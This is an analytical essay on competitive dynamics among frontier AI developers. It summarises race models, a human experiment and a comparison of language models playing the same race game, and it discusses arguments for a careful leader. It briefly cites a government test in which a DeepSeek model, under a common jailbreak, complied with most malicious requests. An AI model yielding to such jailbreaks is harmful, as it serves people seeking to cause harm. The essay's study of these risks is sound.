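In this model, if publishing the weights had a true value of +1, at least one of the five developers would almost certainly publish them, but a majority would also approve publication 97% of the time. Letting each developer decide alone therefore raises the chance of publication by 3 percentage points when publication is good and by 55 points when it is bad. That risk is worth taking only if good opportunities are much more common than bad ones, or if the majority shares a bias against the good ones.

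Institutions often deal with the unilateralist's curse before it does much damage. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising drug that may have side effects. The researcher should usually pass it on, since later trials exist to catch such problems. Armstrong thinks the curse is most serious for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI is an example of all three. Publishing a model's weights fits this description well, because they can't be recalled if later testing finds a problem.

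The unilateralist's curse can also prevent a good action that needs everyone's consent, as Bostrom and colleagues point out. Suppose a joint pause is worth +1 but works only if all five developers agree to it. If each has an independent 16% chance of wrongly refusing, there is a 58% chance that at least one blocks the pause. A majority vote would wrongly reject it only 3% of the time, but the pause would still work only if the outvoted developers also stopped.

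## Race models with identical developers

The examples so far treat each developer's risk as fixed, but a developer chooses much of its risk when it decides how fast to build more capable AI. Economists have begun to model that decision, and in several of their models all developers are identical.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three identical labs during a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses at the start what share of its computing power to spend on capability research for the whole period. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the rest serves customers.

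If the labs put 50% into capability research, takeoff lasts 18 months. Halving the share to 25% lengthens it only to 22.1 months. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so a slower lab does its later research with more chips.

Delay gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability, and a year of their work cuts the later hazard to about 36% of what it would have been. But the lab also spends more months running powerful models, which are dangerous even when nobody is improving them. In most of the cases Gan considers, the extra learning matters more, so delay makes catastrophe less likely.

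A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three. If there is none, each lab has a company worth B, and one of them also wins a prize Π for commercial leadership. Each lab therefore tries to maximise

chance of survival × discount for delay × (B + chance of winning × Π)

Finishing earlier improves a lab's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee a win. If three labs are level, each has a one-in-three chance. A lab that finishes a year before two level rivals has a 55% chance.

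### When a lab will accept another month

Gan measures the benefit of delay by the "value of a month", V, which is how much cumulative hazard would fall if every lab took one month longer. Cumulative hazard, H, is the hazard added up over the takeoff period, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). If V is 1%, the extra month lowers H by 0.01.

Suppose one of N labs considers a month's delay by itself.

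- It reduces the industry's cumulative hazard by only V/N, because the lab is one of N equal sources of danger.
- It costs the lab r, the monthly discount rate, because its payoff comes a month later.
- It also costs the lab κ(N − 1)π/N in lost chances of winning. Here κ measures how strongly the contest rewards an early finish, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value.

The lab stops slowing down when the benefit equals the two costs. Multiplying through by N gives

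V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Under a common rule all the labs delay together. Cumulative hazard falls by the full V and nobody's chance of winning changes, so the only cost is the discount rate:

V = r

Gan sets r at 0.25% a month, κ at 7.5% and π at one half. For three racing labs, the right-hand side is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3%. Under a common rule, the same labs would accept another month of delay for a hazard reduction of only 0.25%. In the main version of the model, V is higher when labs go faster, so labs that require 8.3% go much faster.

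| Three labs | Share of computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Prize awarded by lottery | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule in this table is close to a complete pause on capability research. If the labs can agree to delay by no more than a year, the chance of catastrophe is still 47%.

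How much of the racing is due to the prize depends on the order of the calculation. Under the lottery, where speed doesn't affect who wins, the risk falls by 63 of the 69 percentage points that a common rule would remove, so removing the contest first accounts for about 91% of that reduction. If each lab first had to count all the hazard from its own research, instead of a third of it, removing the contest afterwards would account for only 39%. The two shares average 65%.

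### Where the numbers come from

These figures describe a scenario, and Gan is clear that they aren't estimates of real risk. The 18 months, the 75% and the number of companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then set κ so that this was their best choice. The 8.3% therefore shows how fierce competition would have to be for labs to race at the assumed speed despite a 75% chance of catastrophe, and isn't evidence that real companies compete that fiercely.

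The same method gives milder results when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%. A common rule lowers the risk from 25% to 3.8%. Racing labs require a hazard reduction of 1.7% a month, 6.9 times the 0.25% required under the common rule. In the main case, the ratio is 33. The contest accounts for 69% of the difference in risk if Gan removes it first, and 44% on average over the two orders of removal.

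If the full-speed risk is below about 11.8%, no value of κ fits, because discounting and the shared hazard already push labs beyond the assumed speed without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the danger were 5% to 10%, below this limit. Those estimates aren't conditional on a full-speed takeoff, though, so the figure for the model should be higher. The method also fails if takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, because slowing down then adds too much time near dangerous models.

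The conclusion that competing labs go too fast is more secure than any estimate of how much of the risk comes from the prize. Someone using the model to choose a policy should probably rely on the direction of its results and treat the percentages as examples.

### One lab slows down alone

Gan also calculates what happens when one lab adopts the common rule's 0.06% research share and the others remain free to choose. The others cut their research shares from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This is 27% of the reduction if all three labs followed the rule. Milder restraint by one lab achieves a similar proportion. If one lab cuts its research share to 10%, the risk falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three do.

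With these results, the payoff formula shows why a lab is unlikely to slow down voluntarily. When all three labs race, each has an expected payoff of about 0.48B. If one lab slows alone, its payoff falls to about 0.38B, because its chance of winning the prize drops from a third to roughly 1%. Each rival's payoff rises to about 1.01B, because the rivals are more likely to survive and have one fewer serious competitor. If a common rule made all three slow down, each would get about 1.59B.

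When one lab slows down, its rivals don't always do the same. If one of three labs drops back, the other two are in a closer contest, so a month's head start improves each one's chances of winning more than it did before. This encourages each to go faster. But each also has more to lose from a catastrophe, because it is more likely to win if everyone survives.

For a small amount of restraint near a level race, Gan finds that rivals slow down if

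Π / B > N(N − 2)

and speed up if the prize is smaller. With two labs the right-hand side is zero, so the rival always slows. With three labs the prize must be worth more than three times B, with four labs more than eight times, and with five more than fifteen times. The main case has three labs and a prize of exactly 3B, so slight restraint has no effect on rivals, while drastic restraint makes them slow somewhat. A strategist who wants to know whether a company's restraint will spread therefore needs to know how many rivals it has and how much of the industry's value goes to the winner.

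### The White House accord and open research

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment to safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord doesn't limit speed, so each lab gains as much as before from going faster. In the model, the accord therefore doesn't slow the race, although audits could still reduce risk by getting labs to do more safety work.

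In Gan's model, if every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, labs would raise their capability research from 50% to 75%, the maximum left, and the risk would fall only to 53.6%. Combining the same safety share with a common rule on speed would bring the risk down to 4.1%. If safety research instead became 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% at the old speed, but labs would speed up in response, leaving it at 66%.

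In both calculations, safety improves equally at every lab. Real audits would probably change more at xAI, whose safety framework didn't name anyone with the authority to act on it, than at Anthropic, which already had outside reviews. The model doesn't cover how well the audits would work.

Gan finds one alternative to a common rule that would slow the labs to the coordinated pace, which is for every lab to publish its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead of the others, so the contest would disappear. Each lab's research would also bring every lab closer to dangerous capabilities, so each lab would have to take the whole hazard into account.

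This is an ideal case. Real labs publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. The result also depends on all labs being able to use a finding equally well. A lab with ten times as many chips as the others could probably use the same published method to build a stronger model and get ahead.

### The number of developers

In the main version of Gan's model, adding labs makes each one race harder. With two labs, each requires a hazard reduction of 5.0% a month, rising to 8.3% with three labs and 10.6% with four. The corresponding research shares are 11%, 50% and 95% (the model's maximum). Each additional lab gives the others one more rival to take the prize from and reduces the share of the hazard that each lab takes into account.

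Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion from a different starting point. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

They also find a critical number of firms above which firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Suppose the winner gains 10 if there is no catastrophe, and a catastrophe has a 40% chance of happening and costs every firm 20. The winner's expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. A firm that drops out while a rival reaches AGI has an expected value of −8. Each firm would therefore prefer that nobody build AGI, but would rather win the race than let a rival win it.

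Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the effect on risk reverses at the critical number. UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the paper's three authors work, explains that extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because each can spend more on both safety and capability. A regulator who limited computing power in such a market could therefore increase the risk.

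The authors are more hopeful than Gan about restraint by a single firm. UChicago Harris reports that if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. In Gan's model, whether this happens depends on the size of the prize, and in the main case a lab that slows alone ends up worse off. In both models, a company may sincerely want regulation that binds everyone while it continues to race, which would explain some executives' behaviour without assuming hypocrisy.

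Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project could also make the race safer in some circumstances. A government-sponsored developer that put safety before speed could encourage private firms to be more careful. This is hard to express as a rule about the number of developers, since adding another ordinary firm makes the race more dangerous while adding a cautious one may make it safer.

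An earlier model by one of the same authors reaches a different conclusion about the number of competitors. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) finds that two competitors can be the worst case and that adding more reduces recklessness. Players choose how many restrictions to remove from their technology, and the chance of catastrophe depends only on the player with the fewest restrictions. A player who removes more restrictions than everyone else therefore causes all the additional risk and can't attribute it to others. With more players, a small advantage is also less likely to decide who wins.

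Polborn notes that a third player reduces the pressure to take risks only if the prize is fairly small. The paper's equilibrium condition implies that the player keenest to win must value winning less than avoiding catastrophe. If that player values winning ten times as much as avoiding catastrophe, the third player increases the pressure. So even when all the developers are identical, a strategist can't tell whether a merger would help without knowing how their risks combine and how much they want to win.

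### Identical firms, different outcomes

Identical firms may behave in more than one way in the same situation. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, describes two firms that have the same profit function and can change speed at any time. The safe level of capability rises steadily, but more slowly than a firm's capability can rise at full speed. There is no risk of disaster if both firms stay at the safe level, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, but both may lose everything if either goes beyond it.

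The model's equilibria are pairs of plans in which neither firm would gain by changing its own. The speed at which the safe level rises, as a fraction of full speed, is g. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's rises. The result depends on the "effective hazard", a single number for how dangerous it is to race from the safe level.

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing isn't.
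- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing isn't.

One of the paper's examples has α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, so the two limits are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard of 0.9 is between them. Two firms that start level at the safe limit would each get a value of 0.40 from pacing and 0.345 from racing, measured against their initial profits, so both would prefer to pace. But a firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races gets 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by pacing until the rival catches up and then racing, so it races from the start.

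A strategist could know everything about the typical firm in this example and still be unable to predict whether the firms would race, because that depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Public commitments, or a history of keeping them, could therefore matter a great deal even if they didn't change either firm's profits or fear of disaster.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. In another version of the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, some time after developing it. A firm that secretly goes at full speed can build a lead before its rival notices. With g = ½, for example, a six-month delay allows a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress.

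Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.9 above the safe level, with the other numbers unchanged. Pacing is worth 0.40, while cheating is worth 0.345 if the rival notices at once and 0.417 if it never does. The firms can therefore sustain pacing only if they find out about cheating soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies, such as METR, could shorten the delay. This would help only when the effective hazard is intermediate. When it is low, the firms race however quickly they learn of each other's progress, and when it is high, they can pace despite the delay.

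*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) explicitly uses a representative firm. In its model, stopping is permanent, and the danger ends once both firms have stopped. The representative firm always believes, wrongly, that its rival is about to stop. It therefore expects the highest possible profits from continuing, and stops only when even those profits don't justify the risk. The paper proves that the two firms in the model stop no later than this, provided each sees immediately when the other stops and knows that the other is rational. The two firms also stop no earlier than a monopolist would.

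Fudenberg and Koh use a representative firm more modestly than Karnofsky used Magma. Their representative firm sets a limit on what two competing firms will do, without assuming that either of them resembles it. In the August version of the paper, they dropped the name "representative firm" and called the limit a "frozen-rival" bound.

The limit can fail if a firm suspects that its rival is different. Fudenberg and Koh consider two rational firms, each of which thinks the other might be a "crazy type" that never stops. If they have too little confidence in each other, both race until disaster, although each would have stopped if it had trusted the other to stop. With more confidence, they may stop immediately or may still race. The mere possibility of a reckless company could therefore make the others more dangerous, and a model in which all firms are identical and know it leaves this out.

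### What identical labs hide

Modellers make developers identical to isolate the effect of competition. In Gan's model, three labs have the same computing power, safety research and wish to survive. The chance of catastrophe is 75% when they race and 6% when they follow a common rule. No lab is more reckless than the others, so a single reckless company can't explain the difference. If the labs also differed in carefulness, it would be much harder to tell how much of the risk came from competition. The result challenges the view that a few bad companies are the whole problem.

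Gan states several limits to the model.

- The labs can't change their research share in response to a rival's progress, and they can't choose how much safety research to do. Income from customers during takeoff doesn't count towards their payoffs either. Allowing leads that rivals can see, or different shares for different labs, could change the results.
- Computing power grows at the same rate whatever the labs do, and the model leaves out foreign rivals.
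- A lab's safety research depends on the share of computing power it receives, but doesn't benefit when the total grows.
- The inputs are illustrative, and although numerical checks confirm the equilibria, they don't prove that there are no others.

Gan also counts only the labs' own losses from a catastrophe. Everyone else's would be a reason to go more slowly still.

The assumption that each lab carries a third of the hazard has a large effect on the value of unilateral restraint. Gan doesn't vary it, but the arithmetic is simple. At full speed the industry's cumulative hazard is 1.386, and at the common rule's pace it is 0.06. If one lab slows to that pace and the others don't react, the new total is

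(1 − w) × 1.386 + w × 0.06

where w is the share of the hazard that the lab carries.

| Restrained lab's share of the hazard | Chance of catastrophe after it slows alone | Share of the common rule's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71% | 5% |
| One third | 61% | 20% |
| 60% | 45% | 44% |

With equal labs, the restrained lab's own slowdown cuts the risk from 75% to 61%, and its rivals' slowdown cuts it further to Gan's 57%. That 4-point contribution from rivals is small compared with the effect of which lab slows down. The risk falls 26 percentage points further if the restrained lab accounts for 60% of the hazard rather than 10%. In the model of identical labs, unilateral restraint achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would, but a strategist who relies on that estimate could be wrong by a large factor in either direction, depending on which lab slows down.

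Unequal shares also change how hard each lab wants to race. In Gan's main case, a lab that delays by a month loses about 2.75% through discounting and lost chances of winning, and the delay reduces the industry's cumulative hazard by wV, where w is the lab's share of the hazard. Starting from a level race, a lab with a 60% share would accept another month's delay if V were at least 2.75% / 0.6, or about 4.6%. Two other labs with 20% each would do so only if V were at least about 13.8%. V never gets that high in Gan's main case, so those two would go as fast as they could.

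The most dangerous lab has the strongest reason to slow down, if it knows it is the most dangerous. A careless lab may well underestimate how much of the risk it creates, and would then race as hard as the others.

Polborn finds that even when developers differ in how much they want to win, they all choose the same level of restrictions in any equilibrium without randomised choices. A developer with more restrictions than the least careful one gives up some of its chance of winning without making anyone safer, so it relaxes its restrictions to match. The equilibrium depends only on the developer that values winning most.

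Suppose three players value winning at 0.1, 0.1 and 1, on a scale where avoiding a catastrophe is worth 1. Their average is 0.4, but they behave like three players who all value winning at 1. Persuading the two careful players to value winning half as much would lower the average without changing how anyone behaves. An observer who saw all three using the same restrictions might reasonably conclude that they were alike and try to persuade any one of them, though only persuading the third could make a difference.

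## When the careful developer is ahead, level or behind

In a model where all labs are identical, safety doesn't depend on which lab wins the race. Many strategists think the winner matters a lot, because a careful developer with a long lead could use the time to make its AI safe. To test that idea, a model needs developers that differ in capability, and preferably in attitude to safety as well.

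### How a lead pays for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has its own capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A weaker team can therefore win by skipping precautions. A team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.8 scores 0.1 and loses to a team with capability 0.6 and safety 0.4, which scores 0.2. The winner has a 60% chance of causing a disaster.

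In Armstrong and colleagues' model, every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is called "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity is measured relative to the gap between success and disaster, so a team that comes to fear disaster more has a lower enmity, even if it likes its rivals no better.

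Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake, the runner-up must set its own safety just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. Winning this way is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up gives up when these are equal, so the leader can afford a safety level of

s = Δ / e

up to the maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. With an enmity of 0.5, the same lead pays for a safety level of 0.6. If the teams are level, neither can afford any precautions.

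### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues compared this case with two others, in which teams know only their own capability or nobody's. Each capability is a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is large, skill matters more than skipping precautions. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for µ = 2 and e = 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
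|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 53% | 67% |

The race is safest when no team knows where it stands. Such a team gains little on average by dropping a few precautions, because it probably isn't close enough to a rival for that to change who wins. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks. When every team knows where all the others stand, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close behind.

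Knowing rivals' capabilities can also lower the risk. With two teams, µ = 1 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 56% if teams know only their own capability and 42% if they know everyone's. Extra teams usually raise the risk, but not when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability. With µ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

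Secrecy has the opposite effect in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, making pacing harder. The models differ because Armstrong's teams choose their safety once, so they can use information only to judge when a gamble is worthwhile, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond when they see a rival speed up, which discourages cheating.

### When attitudes differ too

Armstrong's teams differ in capability but all have the same enmity. The derivation still works if their enmity differs. The runner-up's decision limits the leader's safety, so the e in Δ / e is then the runner-up's enmity, and the leader's own enmity has no effect.

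Suppose a careful developer has an enmity of 0.3, a careless one has an enmity of 1, and whichever is ahead leads by 0.3.

| Careful developer's position | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead | 0.3 | 70% |
| Level | 0 | 100% |
| Behind | 1 | 0% |

With these numbers, the outcome is best when the careful developer is behind, second best when it is ahead, and worst when the two are level. When the careful developer leads, it has to stay ahead of a rival that will take almost any risk to win. The careless developer takes every precaution when it leads, because nobody is pressing it.

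This would be a poor reason to tell careful companies to fall back. In the model, precautions only slow a leader down, and every team knows exactly how dangerous its AI is. Real developers may be careless because they underestimate the danger, or because an earlier release brings in money, and such a company would probably not use its lead to take more precautions. But the example shows that a leader's caution depends partly on who is chasing it, which a strategist can't learn by studying the leader alone.

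### Players with many rivals and players with few

Developers can also differ in how many competitors they have. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, simulated populations of 100 to about 1,000 players, each racing against its neighbours in a network. A player either always takes precautions or never does. Skipping them is cheaper and faster, but may cause a disaster that wipes out the player's own winnings. Players tend to copy neighbours who earn more.

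If everyone has the same number of neighbours and the main prize is within reach, unsafe play spreads at some levels of risk even though all players would be better off if everyone played safe. When skipping precautions makes a player 50% faster, this happens when the chance of disaster is between 33% and 78%. Cimpeanu and colleagues see a case for regulation in that range.

The case for regulation is weaker when a few players, called hubs, have many connections and most have few. Unsafe play becomes less common across much of the range but not all of it, so some regulation is still necessary. In a very long race, where players care more about everyday profits than the final prize, players in an even network may take too few worthwhile risks. An uneven network largely solves that problem without a regulator, but it occasionally leads players to take risks that aren't worthwhile.

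Hubs probably have this effect because they run more races, earn more and attract imitators. An unsafe hub soon has unsafe neighbours, which reduces the hub's earnings, while a safe hub with safe neighbours keeps doing well. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each player's earnings by its number of neighbours, the benefit almost disappeared. They also found that regulators could concentrate on hubs, because in the long race, forcing only the best-connected player to be safe usually made the whole population safe, although it sometimes stopped useful innovation.

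This is hard to apply to frontier developers. There are only about ten, and most compete with all the others, which is much closer to the even network. The players also risk only their own winnings, so the model leaves out the harm that one developer's carelessness could do to others, which is the main reason to worry about it.

### The Saviour's Trap

A developer that does worry about its rivals' carelessness may race because of it. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players deciding whether to deploy AGI. Deployment costs I. If the AGI is safe, it is worth V to whoever deploys first, and in the simplest version the other player gets nothing. If it is misaligned, both lose D. Suppose a player thinks its own AGI would be safe with probability π_self and its rival's with probability π_rival. Going first instead of second is then worth

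π_self × V − I + D × (π_self − π_rival)

If the players are equally safe, the last term is zero. The size of the catastrophe then does not affect a player's wish to go first, because both players suffer equally whoever causes it. If a player thinks it is safer than its rival, the last term gives it an extra reason to hurry, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". The Saviour's Trap is that the players who most fear a catastrophe may race the hardest, because the premium grows with D.

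For example, suppose V = 50, I = 10 and D = 200, and a player thinks its own AGI is 60% likely to be safe and its rival's is 50% likely to be safe.

- If it deploys first, it expects 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 200 − 10 = −60.
- If its rival deploys first, it expects −0.5 × 200 = −100.

It deploys, although it would much rather nobody did.

This reasoning is sound for one developer if its estimates are right and its rival is about to deploy. It goes wrong when both developers reason this way. Suppose each gives itself a 60% chance of avoiding a catastrophe and the other 50%, but the true figure for both is 50%. Each hurries to deploy first to protect the world from the other, and whichever wins has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe.

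Hurrying can also cancel out the careful developer's advantage. In Tan's model, the chance that an AGI is safe after τ years of safety research is 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is the speed of learning. Suppose this chance would be 60% for the careful developer after two years and 50% for its careless rival. If the race forces them to deploy after one year, the chances are only 37% and 29%. It is still safer for the careful developer to win that race, but it would have been safer still for the careless one to deploy after two years of research.

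The problem gets worse with more developers. If five companies each believe they are the safest, at least four are wrong. The premium is also largest for the company that most overrates itself, so that company has the strongest reason to deploy first. Tan compares this to the unilateralist's curse.

Several companies make arguments of this kind. Tan cites Dario Amodei, who has argued that being at the frontier gives Anthropic influence over the industry's safety standards. Elon Musk presented xAI as a corrective to OpenAI and Google, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has described US-led AGI as a hedge against authoritarian alternatives. Anthropic and xAI can't both be the safest, and Anthropic has the better claim because it scores far higher in the AI Safety Index. But either company can be led to race by believing that it is the safest.

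Tan suggests that developers agree to share the winnings, since two equally safe players who split V evenly have no reason to hurry. But this wouldn't be enough for a player who distrusts its rival. In the example above, an even split makes going first worth −75 and going second −87.5, so the distrustful player still deploys. That player needs evidence that its rival is careful too. Fudenberg and Koh found that once two rational firms trust each other fairly well, the chance that they race forever shrinks roughly with the square of the odds that a firm is irrational. Cutting those odds to a tenth would therefore cut the chance about a hundredfold.

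### People who fall behind

In these models, developers work out their best move and make it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which people played such a race for small amounts of money. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 finished. Each person ran an imaginary company and competed with one other person.

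In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. After five rounds, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. When it ended, the player in front won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them equally.

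The winner, but not the loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

People chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% in each of the other two. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to compare the 60% and 90% groups, and found no difference. People's willingness to gamble, measured beforehand, didn't predict how often they chose Unsafe.

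The rules help explain why even a maximum risk of 90% didn't deter people from choosing Unsafe. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe choice wins the whole prize instead of half of it. Even in the 90% group, that choice carries only a 10% risk of a setback, and it raises expected earnings from 59 points to about 99.

The opponent's last choice mattered more. After an opponent chose Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model. The evidence about falling behind is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players chose Safe, those who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result only just reached statistical significance in one of the two fullest models and did not reach it in the other. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the tendency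 disappeared or slightly reversed. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had failed.

The experiment suggests that a careless rival can make a careful player careless, whatever that player's general attitude to risk. But the players didn't endanger anyone else, so the experiment can't show how people would behave if a setback harmed the public.

### Language models in the same race

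Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models and compared their first five rounds with those of the 340 people. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. People chose it 56% of the time, and three of Google's Gemini models chose it between 73% and 83% of the time.

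The people also varied much more than most of the models. A computer program sorted the players' records into eleven common patterns of play, and people showed all eleven. GPT-5-nano followed three mostly safe patterns in 95% of its races. All of Claude Opus 5's races followed one of two patterns, each of which began with both sides choosing Safe. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average, but about half of its races didn't fit any common pattern.

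Even one model's average can describe hardly any of its races. Claude Opus 5 averaged 33% Unsafe, but it chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was high. A researcher who simulates an AI race with copies of one model is again assuming identical developers, and the choice of model may determine the result. The prompt's wording also has a large effect. Telling a model that its company's executive loved risk instead of avoiding it raised its rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

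The models may not have understood the game either. Pham and colleagues tested a different, smaller model, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time.

In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. With a risk-loving prompt, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). Pham and colleagues think this may be a composition effect, since players who often choose Unsafe move faster and end up in front. People who won their two-player races had also chosen Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than those who lost.

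If skipping precautions makes a company faster, careless companies will tend to take the lead. A careful company will need some other advantage to stay ahead, such as better researchers or more chips.

### The argument for a careful leader

People who want a careful developer in the lead usually assume that somebody will build very powerful AI soon, whatever any one company does. The leader will decide how thoroughly to test the most dangerous systems, and it can spend longer testing them if its rivals are far behind. On this view, governments should help careful developers build a long lead.

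Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a version of this argument about countries. It estimates that American developers were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones in May 2026, and says that a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 would be "enormously advantageous". It argues that in a close race, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments might avoid regulating them for fear of falling behind.

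Anthropic also argues that Chinese developers are less careful. It reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025. In a US government test using a common jailbreak, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

The essay describes two possible versions of 2028. In one, the United States has tightened its controls on chip exports and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models by training on their answers. American developers are one to two years ahead, and democracies have time to set the rules for AI. In the other, the US government has done neither, and Chinese models are a few months behind, cheap and widely used. Anthropic thinks a large American lead would make talks with China about safety more productive. Much of its case for a lead concerns repression and military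 power, which would be reasons to want one even if American companies were no more careful than Chinese ones.

Armstrong's formula supports part of this argument, since a longer lead allows the leader more safety. But holding a rival back may also increase its enmity. If chip controls double the lead from 0.3 to 0.6 and double the rival's enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety stays at 0.6. Tan expects a leader to wait if it knows that its rival can't deploy for a long time. But when the leader is about to deploy, the rival may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. A lead can also vanish by chance, as in *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), where the state that starts behind may catch up or overtake.

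A careful company's lead can be much shorter than its country's lead. Suppose the top American company is 18 months ahead of China but only a month ahead of another American company. If the leader pauses alone, it loses first place after a month. The company that overtakes it could be xAI, which has a lower safety score than some Chinese companies. To use the 18 months, the American companies would have to slow down together.

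### Would the leader spend its lead?

A lead makes AI safer only if the leader gives up some of it for safety, for instance by taking time for alignment research. In the favourable scenario in Anthropic's essay, the American lead is still growing in 2028. That doesn't prove that American developers are rushing, because if chip controls halved Chinese developers' speed, American developers could work a quarter more slowly and still pull away. But the essay's policy proposals don't include such a slowdown.

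Some people would rather found a new careful company than help an existing one, which adds another competitor to the race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a third team raises the risk in every row of the table above, and extra firms also raise it in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. Both results apply to newcomers that want to win as much as everyone else does.

A newcomer with less enmity than the existing rival may not increase the risk of disaster. Suppose a leader is 0.3 ahead of a rival with an enmity of 1, so its safety is 0.3. A new company then arrives only 0.1 behind the leader. If the newcomer's enmity is 0.2, the leader could maintain a safety level of 0.5 against it, so the old rival still limits the leader's safety to 0.3. If the newcomer's enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises from 70% to 80%.

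A careful newcomer might also do good by publishing safety methods or persuading governments to act. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that a firm can slow its rivals by committing to go slowly itself. But this works only if the rivals believe the commitment, and a company that says it needs to be at the frontier to have any influence will struggle to convince them.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in its argument. In its essay, it asks the US government to limit Chinese rivals' access to chips, punish companies that copy American models and promote American AI abroad. All three would probably help Anthropic's business, and none would restrict what it builds. The argument could still be right. Anyone can check the figures about Chinese safety testing, but it is much harder to check how Anthropic would use a long lead. Restoring the promise to pause that it weakened would be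 better evidence of how it would act than a scenario.

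## Rules that reach some developers and not others

A law can force a company to test its models thoroughly, whether or not its leaders have promised to, but only if the law applies to that company. As of December 2026, the rules that apply to a frontier developer depend on where it offers its models, how big it is, and sometimes a government decision about that company alone.

### Which rules apply to whom

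| Rules | What brings a developer under them | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|
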